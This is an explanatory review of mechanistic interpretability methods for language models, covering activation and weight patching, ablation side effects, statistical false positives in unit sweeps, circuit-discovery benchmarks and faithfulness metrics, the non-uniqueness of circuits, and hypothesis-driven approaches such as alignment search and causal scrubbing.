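Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five layers at a time in a run with a noisy subject, and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. They then edited the fact at one layer, for instance to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, and calculated

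rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

At layer 6, the default for ROME, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

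Part of this result comes from how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing procedures and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer to edit explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2%.

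Noise can't be the only cause of the lack of connection, because Hase and colleagues report the same result when they located facts by setting representations to zero. The noise may still give a misleading map, since Zhang and Nanda found no peak in the MLPs when they replaced tokens instead. Hase and colleagues found the closest link in a task that copies the conditions of tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing explained about 3% more of the variation in that task.

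Their own explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They think tracing is still useful for showing where the model carries a fact during normal use, which is a different question from where best to intervene. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a search found the right place, because an edit elsewhere might have worked equally well.

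### Copying weights instead of activations

Restoring a unit's activation can't distinguish a source from a relay, because the saved activation already includes the effects of earlier units. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose copying the unit's weights instead in *Weight Patching*. They give the same prompt to a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions, and copy one unit's weights from that version into the base model.

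Suppose unit A produces a signal, unit B passes it on, and training changed only A. A outputs 0 in the base model and 1 in the trained model. The table shows how much of the signal each intervention reproduces in the base model.

| Unit | Copy its activation | Copy its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 1 | 1 |
| B (relay) | 1 | 0 |

B's activation carries the signal with it. B's weights bring back nothing, because A still outputs 0 and B has nothing to relay.

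To measure the recovery, Sun and colleagues first find the direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. F is the similarity between the model's state and this direction at a chosen layer. The score of a unit c is

effect of c = (F with c's weights copied − F in the base model) / (F in the trained model − F in the base model)

One study compared copying activations with copying weights in Llama-3.2-3B, using the instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mostly picked out neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. One would expect these results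 if the heads relay a signal that the neurons create.

A further test by Sun and colleagues supports this account. They estimated which neurons feed into each of the 20 top heads. In three Llama models, the average overlap between these neurons and those from weight patching was 34% to 37%.

Weight patching locates only what differs between two models. If both store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the method can't locate that fact in either one. It can also miss a source if training changed two parts of the network together, so that neither works without the other. And it needs a reliable direction to measure against, which Sun and colleagues obtained for only six of the instruction types in their benchmark.

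Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient estimate took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the true top 1,000 in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

### When the intervention disturbs other units

Neuroscientists have seen the same brain area appear essential or unnecessary depending on how they removed it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a small area in the zebra finch brain. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area essential for the bird's learned song.

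When researchers silenced Nif in five birds with a drug, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without HVC. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no effect. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, which began to sing again two days later, and their song was much the same as before.

To find out why, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where the operation succeeded, HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC can produce the song without Nif, but that it stops working properly when it suddenly loses Nif's input. They found a similar conflict in rats, which could no longer perform a learned sequence of lever presses when a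 drug silenced their motor cortex, but rats with permanent damage there still could.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for recovery after permanent damage. The area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over its work. Otchy and colleagues argue against relearning, because the song returned in its original form without practice. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, by Reardon (2015), the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth says that any single manipulation may give only partial information, because the brain works on several timescales.

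A language model's weights stay fixed during a sweep, so later units cannot adjust to an ablation, and every ablation resembles the sudden silencing of Nif. Training the model further after the ablation would let later units adjust, but the model could also learn a new way to do the task. Mean or optimal ablation is a more practical check, because a unit that only supplies a steady input should score much lower under either method.

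Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar puzzle in a small network that plays Space Invaders. They removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing a connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

So the loop's high score depends on neuron 0 still being active when the loop is removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the network's most important functions to connections through which neurons inhibit themselves and each other. A likely explanation is that neuron 0 sends the wrong signals to the rest of the network without the loop.

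They also removed elements in many random combinations and averaged each element's effect across the combinations. This ranked neuron 0 first and traced its contribution mainly to the loop, so they conclude that single removals had understated its contribution. In this case the sweep identified the right connection, but a researcher who looked only at neurons would have dismissed neuron 0.

As a more general safeguard, Hu and colleagues suggest that before intervening, researchers state what operation the unit is supposed to perform and predict which later activations should change, where and when, and which should stay the same. If removing a supposed name-copying head also disrupts units that have nothing to do with names, the drop in performance is poor evidence that the head copies names.

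### High scores by chance

If a researcher tests a unit that has no effect and accepts results that would occur by chance 5% of the time, the risk of a false positive is 5%. In a sweep, these risks add up:

expected false positives = number of units without an effect × 0.05

If no unit has an effect, testing each one at a 5% significance threshold would produce about seven false positives on average among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and almost 23,000 among the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the 144 heads is 1 − 0.95^144, or 99.9%.

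The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00035. This stricter threshold misses more units with small but real effects. Fakhar and Hilgetag used this correction and also compared their results with control networks that received noise instead of the game or had shuffled weights.

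Many sweeps report the units with the highest scores without testing significance. Patching the same unit on the same prompts always gives the same result, so the randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose that 1,152 heads have no average effect on a behaviour, but that each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.1 / √25 = 0.02. The highest score will typically be about 0.07 in size, which could be mistaken for a real effect. Measuring the top heads again on new prompts would show that their effects are close to zero.

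Méloux and colleagues found large variation between prompts in GPT-2 small, and argue that a unit's effect is better seen as a random quantity than as a fixed property. They also found that searches for circuits amplify this variation, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their results are.

An exact sweep measures each unit's effect on each prompt, so a researcher can do a basic check of the ranking's stability without running the model again. They can repeatedly resample the prompts, recalculate the ranking, and count how often each unit stays in the top 20. The same approach works for gradient-based circuit searches, but searches that remove connections one after another have to be rerun for each sample.

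Some lists of units are far more stable than others. Qin and colleagues report that their method finds the same critical neurons in a given model for any text longer than ten tokens, in five languages, and after further training. In Llama-3.3-70B, the set settled at seven neurons once they used enough noise samples. But these neurons support every task, so a perfectly repeatable list can still consist of false positives for any particular behaviour.

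Training the same kind of model again is a harder test. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same across training stages and model sizes, but the units that carried it out changed. A list of heads or neurons may therefore apply to only one trained model, even if the explanation of what they do applies more widely.

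## How well do searches recover a known mechanism?

To measure comprehensiveness and precision, a researcher needs a network whose mechanism is already known. This can be a trained model in which people have worked out a circuit by hand, or a network built or trained to contain a particular mechanism.

### Circuits worked out by hand

The most common reference is the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it with three others, which complete "17" with a later year, complete Python documentation, and predict the letters of an acronym. The paper's version of the IOI circuit has 963 connections, and the acronym circuit has only eight heads.

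These circuits are an imperfect standard for judging a search. Researchers found them by intervention, so they may lack the same units that any search by intervention tends to miss. Wang and colleagues showed that their own circuit was incomplete, so the extra heads that Conmy and colleagues found with ACDC could be false positives or real parts of the mechanism that are missing from that circuit.

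The reference circuits also differ in quality. Geng and colleagues tested each one by replacing everything outside it with activations from other prompts and comparing the resulting answers with the intact model's. The answers matched 99% of the time for the IOI circuit, but only 34% of the time for the Python documentation circuit. On the Python task, three of the four automatic searches they tried found circuits that did slightly better on average than the reference.

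### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which units carry out which step. InterpBench extends the idea to more realistic transformers with known circuits, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). It contains 86 such networks.

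Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested three searches on 17 of these tasks and counted the connections that each missed or wrongly included. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, made 3.61 errors per task on average. EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps, made 2.98. Their own method, CircuitLasso, made 3.16. It predicts each unit's activation from those of earlier units and makes no interventions.

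Most of the errors were missed connections, which made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso. On these networks, the searches did worse on comprehensiveness than on precision, though a looser cut-off would have missed fewer connections and added false positives. CircuitLasso's success suggests that correlations alone may be enough to recover the circuit, in which case these networks may be too simple to test what interventions add.

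Other studies compare whole rankings, which avoids choosing a cut-off. They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random connection from outside it. Suppose A and B belong to the circuit, C and D don't, and the search ranks them A, C, B, D. The circuit connection ranks higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits in other networks and reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on unseen models, but the paper limits its conclusions to models with built-in circuits.

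### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For most behaviours there is no answer key, so researchers score a circuit by how the model behaves with and without it. Arora and colleagues use two such scores:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything replaced) / (intact model − everything replaced)

completeness = (model without the circuit − everything replaced) / (intact model − everything replaced)

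Each term is the value of the metric in that condition. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the researcher replaces every unit's activation, 3.65 when only the circuit stays intact, and 1.2 when the researcher replaces only the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour.

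Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary units. An example shows how the three scores relate to comprehensiveness and precision. Suppose a model has 100 heads, of which heads A and B can each produce the behaviour alone and the other 98 do nothing for it.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensiveness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
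| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| All 100 heads | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2% |

Faithfulness is perfect in every row, so it doesn't show that the first circuit lacks B or that the last one has 98 useless heads. Completeness reveals the missing head. Only a minimality test reveals the useless heads, but a test that removes one head at a time would also count B as unnecessary.

If the behaviour needed both A and B, a circuit with only A would have a faithfulness of 0 but a perfect completeness score, which is also 0. The two scores detect different omissions, so a researcher needs both.

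### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of these searches. Its four kinds of task are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% right.

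The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. CPR suits a search for units that help the model do the task, while CMD suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour, including units that work against it.

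CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. If a search leaves out units that lower the right answer's logit, the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. Suppose faithfulness is 0 for all circuits below half the model's size and 2 for all larger ones. CPR is then 1, the same as if every circuit matched the model exactly, but CMD is also 1, which is worse than the score of the benchmark's random circuits.

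The benchmark also includes one InterpBench-style network trained to do IOI with a known circuit. The table gives the AUROC for that network, and the CMD for the three other cases in which *MIB* had enough compute to patch every connection individually.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
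| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, gradients along a path of inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, gradients along a path of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

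EAP-IG along a path of inputs did best on average across all tasks and both scores. Selecting whole units worked badly, probably because including a unit means including all of its outgoing connections.

Exact patching, the only exhaustive interventional search in the table, gave surprisingly mixed results. It was the best method for IOI in GPT-2, but its faster approximations did much better in Qwen-2.5, and it did worse than random on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so it was run on fewer prompts, and the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second problem also affects EAP, so it can't explain why EAP did so much better. Using too few prompts would make the ranking noisier, which would move the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than down to 0.28. The result on the known circuit therefore remains unexplained,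 and it comes from a single network.

### Later results on the benchmark

In 2025 three teams entered eight methods in a shared task based on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that a method that averages the results of four searches had the highest CPR scores. On IOI in GPT-2 it scored 2.43, against 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG along a path of inputs. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. Its method had a CMD of 0.08 or less in almost every case the team entered, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

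The leading method in September 2026 was a learned mask from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best method. It trains a score for every unit or connection. Each training step chooses a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring units intact, mixes counterfactual activations into the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces a single ranking for circuits of every size.

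A CPR of 5.6 also means that these circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The paper points out this flaw in CPR and also notes that large circuits dominate the score, because CPR gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. For example, if a random ranking has a faithfulness of 0 until half the connections are included and then rises steadily to 1, it gets a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25.

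In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared Matryoshka attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka attribution did better on CPR, one of the benchmark's two scores, mostly because its circuits exceeded the model's own performance. JuntaLearner did much better on the other score, CMD, where lower is better. Their reported results average about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution.

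They also reported two scores based on removing a circuit. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when they patch the circuit, or 1 minus completeness as defined above. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks, so it penalises units that support everything the model does.

In their main experiments, on 15 combinations of model and task, exact patching did much better than it had in *MIB*. This time the units were attention heads. The averages below give more weight to small circuits.

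| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, ranked by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, ranked by signed effect | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

An ordinary sweep over heads therefore almost matched a method designed to account for interactions between them. How the researchers ranked the results mattered more than the choice of method. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect puts some that suppress the behaviour near the top, and removing those heads strengthens the behaviour instead of destroying it. The sweep's main disadvantage was its running time in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with about 15 for JuntaLearner.

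A sweep with a good average score can still describe a known circuit incorrectly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name mover heads of GPT-2's IOI circuit and their backups separately, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, although the name movers normally produce the behaviour. The order matched the known mechanism only when they also held samples of later units at their original values, which gave effects of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads.

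### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

All of these comparisons assume that a better circuit gets a better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026, using the four hand-found circuits described above and ten InterpBench networks. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size because a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the behaviour.

They scored each circuit twice, on separate sets of 100 prompts:

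- Faithfulness (F) was the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the circuit, so higher is better.
- Behaviour (Q) was the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. For the task with the years, it was the share of answers that gave a valid later year.

A pair counts as misranked if one circuit has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

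They first made circuits without any search, by removing some connections from a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the language models, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs for the task with the years, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness gave 25.5 percentage points fewer valid answers on average.

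They then ran four automatic searches 30 times per task and compared circuits found by the same search. The table shows the results for the language models when activations were replaced with those from other prompts.

| Search | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 1.96 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |

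Using logit difference or probability instead of KL divergence gave similar rates. But the losses are small enough that chance could account for some of the reversals, since with 100 test prompts a loss of one point is one changed answer. KL divergence and Q can also give conflicting results without either being wrong, because KL divergence compares whole distributions while Q depends only on the answer. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can change the answer.

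Geng and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to an effect of the test itself, which they call context distortion. Suppose a circuit includes a head but not one of the earlier heads that it reads from. To test the circuit, the researcher replaces the earlier head's output with its output on another prompt. The head inside the circuit then receives a different input and computes something it would not compute in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because its units happen to work with the replaced signals, rather than because they cause the behaviour in normal use.

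To test the explanation, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated faithfulness. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other. In 96 pairs, at least one selection put the two circuits in the right order on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically the excluded inputs of a single unit, was enough.

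This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the reversals, since nothing else changed. It isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not have computed by itself. The researchers also had to know which circuit was better before they could look for signals to correct the order.

The standard for "better" has a similar weakness. To calculate Q, Geng and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which again altered the inputs to the circuit's units. Q therefore doesn't measure what these units do in the intact model, and a circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism. The study shows that two reasonable scores based on interventions often rank circuits differently, but not how often either score identifies the true mechanism.

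### Is there one right answer?

Comparing a circuit with a reference makes sense only if the reference is the one correct answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether there is only one correct circuit, using networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

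They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each of the 85 circuits as a series of logic gates. One circuit can have several interpretations because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, while a gate's output is 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts everything above 0.2 as 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. They accepted any interpretation that fitted the activations of every neuron in the circuit, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

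Starting from a candidate algorithm did not identify a unique mechanism either. One search tested two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates, looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits to save time. No network had only one interpreted circuit. The number of explanations per gate fell as networks learned more gates at once, up to about four gates.

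The count of 85 somewhat overstates the variety because it treats a working circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection as separate answers. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

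Méloux and colleagues suggest that if an explanation lets people predict and control what the network does, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. This view works for someone who wants to change a behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which units the model really uses. For that, they suggest stricter criteria would be needed, such as a causal reason for every unit that the explanation leaves out.

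These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. The effect of learning several gates gives some reason to think so, since a language model has to use the same units for a huge number of tasks. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Later evidence from language models has made the problem harder to dismiss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits with the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to almost the same final vector, and a small difference in that vector doesn't change the answer if the model is reasonably confident.

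But different circuits for a task aren't always equivalent. Mahale found that circuits from different published settings were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task can have low faithfulness on another. It argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and that a search over all the examples would merge these mechanisms into one circuit.

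*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) comes closest to a complete enumeration in language models. It used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

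Changing all 12 neurons was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. These subsets are enough to disturb an answer, which is easier than producing one. Activations from unrelated questions also had much of the same effect. So a successful intervention on a group of neurons doesn't mean that group is the only one that would work, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has several complete mechanisms for answering the question.

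If several circuits in a model can each produce a behaviour, a search's comprehensiveness score depends on which of them the researcher includes in the reference. Suppose there are two such circuits, each with ten heads and none shared, and a search returns exactly one of them. Its comprehensiveness is 100% if the reference is the circuit it found, 0% if the reference is the other one, and 50% if the reference includes both.

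## Does the search need a prior hypothesis about where the computation occurs?

A sweep doesn't require a guess about which units on its list matter, because it tests them all in the same way. Researchers found the negative name movers in GPT-2 small this way. These heads lower the logit of the correct name, so someone looking only where they expected to find helpful heads could easily have missed them. But the researcher still has to make several other choices before the first run, and those choices limit what the sweep can find.

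### What the researcher decides in advance

The examples in this table come from sweeps described in earlier sections.

| Decision | Example | What the sweep could not find |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly | Units that cause wrong answers |
| Contrast | "man" in place of "nurse" | Units with the same activation for both words |
| Metric | Probability of the right name | One of the two negative name movers |
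| Positions | The word for the profession only | Neurons that matter only at later words |
| Units | Attention heads | Individual MLP neurons |

Choosing which token positions to test already requires a hypothesis about where the computation occurs. A researcher who changes neurons only at "nurse" assumes that the model's important processing of gender happens there, and the sweep can't correct that assumption because it doesn't test other positions.

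Location also matters when the search runs in stages. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to start with large units, such as the residual stream after each layer, and then move to smaller ones. This saves many runs, but the results of the first stage determine where the researcher looks in the second. As with block patching, opposite effects can cancel out, so that a layer looks unimportant and the researcher never tests its heads. The study of Gaperon-8B, for instance, tested single heads in only 4 of the model's 32 layers. There were good reasons for choosing those layers, but the search was exhaustive only within them.

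### How the contrast decides which units can appear

Indirect object identification (IOI) illustrates the effect of the contrast. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Of three hypothetical units, the first records which name occurs twice, the second records whether that name came first or second in "John and Mary", and the third records only that some name occurs twice. The table shows which of these units a sweep could detect with each of four counterfactual prompts.

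| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Which name occurs twice | Its place in the pair | That some name occurs twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Can appear | Can appear | Always zero |
| Mary and John … Mary | Can appear | Always zero | Always zero |
| Mary and John … John | Always zero | Can appear | Always zero |
| John and Mary … Alice | Can appear | Can appear | Can appear |

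The effects are zero for any model and metric because the patch replaces an activation with an identical one. A researcher who used only the second prompt would conclude that the order of the names does not affect the model's output.

Heimersheim and Nanda discuss all of these prompts except "Mary and John … John", which is unusual because its right answer is still "Mary". The two runs therefore have almost the same logit difference, which leaves denoising almost no difference to restore. Noising can still work, because if later heads rely on the unit that records whether the repeated name came first or second, patching in "second" could shift their output from "Mary" towards "John".

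The prompt with "Alice" reveals the most units but gives the least information about what each one does. That is why small changes suit a first sweep, while Heimersheim and Nanda recommend varied prompts for checking a finished circuit. Even the prompt with "Alice" misses some units, such as those that respond to the language of the text. Finding those would take a counterfactual in another language, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of replacing "The Colosseum is in" with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

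The contrast between paired prompts contains a hypothesis about which information the behaviour depends on, but not about where in the model that information is represented. Zero and mean ablation don't need a counterfactual prompt, but they also give high scores to units that support every task. Arora and colleagues tried their neuron search without paired prompts, because researchers often don't know enough about a behaviour to write a matched counterfactual. They estimated the effect of moving each neuron's activation to zero, and neurons again gave circuits about as small and faithful as those from learned features. Their metric still contained a contrast, since it was the logit of one verb form minus that of the other.

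### Starting from a hypothesis

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining networks. A researcher using "where-then-what", which includes sweeps, first finds a circuit and then works out what it computes. A researcher using "what-then-where" first proposes an algorithm and then looks for the places in the network that carry out its steps.

Alignment search is the main method of the second kind. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher thinks it calculates s = x + y first and then s + z. To test whether a group of neurons holds s:

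1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 9 and save the neurons' activations. According to the algorithm, s is 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which the right answer is 6, and patch in the saved activations.
3. Calculate what the algorithm would give with the same replacement, which is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also gives 12.

If the neurons held y + z instead, the network would give 1 + 14 = 15. The researcher repeats the swap for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An accuracy of 100% means that, in every pair tested, swapping the neurons' values had the same effect on the output as swapping the value of s.

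A large network has too many groups of neurons to test them all. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations that behave like a chosen variable, such as the sum of two numbers, so it can find a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. A sweep of individual neurons might give each of them a small score without revealing that together they represent the sum.

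Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis rather than searching for where the computation occurs. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, ask the researcher to state what information is present in each part of the model and how the model combines it. Such a hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head passes on only which name occurs twice. The researcher could then replace the head's output on the prompt about John and the milk with its output on any other sentence in which "John" occurs twice, such as "While Tom and John were cooking, John passed a spoon to". Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any sentence. The researcher makes all the permitted replacements together and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the head also passes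 on the position of the repeated name, the sentence about Tom will supply the wrong position, and performance will probably drop.

One way to score the result is

share of loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss after the replacements) / (baseline loss − original loss)

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are and the baseline is the loss of random guessing. With invented losses of 2.2 for guessing, 0.2 for the original model and 0.6 after the replacements, the hypothesis recovers (2.2 − 0.6) / (2.2 − 0.2) = 80%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation that developed the method, applies it to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

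A hypothesis can score highly without being useful. For example, the claim that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. Researchers therefore have to prefer specific hypotheses, which allow more replacements and so are easier to refute.

Both methods can show what information a unit carries and can show that a proposed explanation is wrong. An ordinary sweep can do neither, since it only ranks units by the size of their effect. But alignment search can't find an algorithm that nobody proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss the network's actual causal structure. Méloux and colleagues add that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even a perfect match doesn't settle which algorithm a network uses, as they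 showed with the small network that fitted two different algorithms for XOR.

The two strategies sometimes lead to the same units. Feucht and colleagues used alignment search on predefined arithmetic tasks to find directions in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, then picked out 28 neurons whose outputs point along those directions. They describe these neurons as a mechanism for addition in base 10, which the model reuses for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in the same layer by a gradient estimate of their effect, without assuming an algorithm. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons on addition problems, and 14 of the 15 reference neurons for weekdays. Forty neurons drawn at random from the layer's 14,336 would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average.

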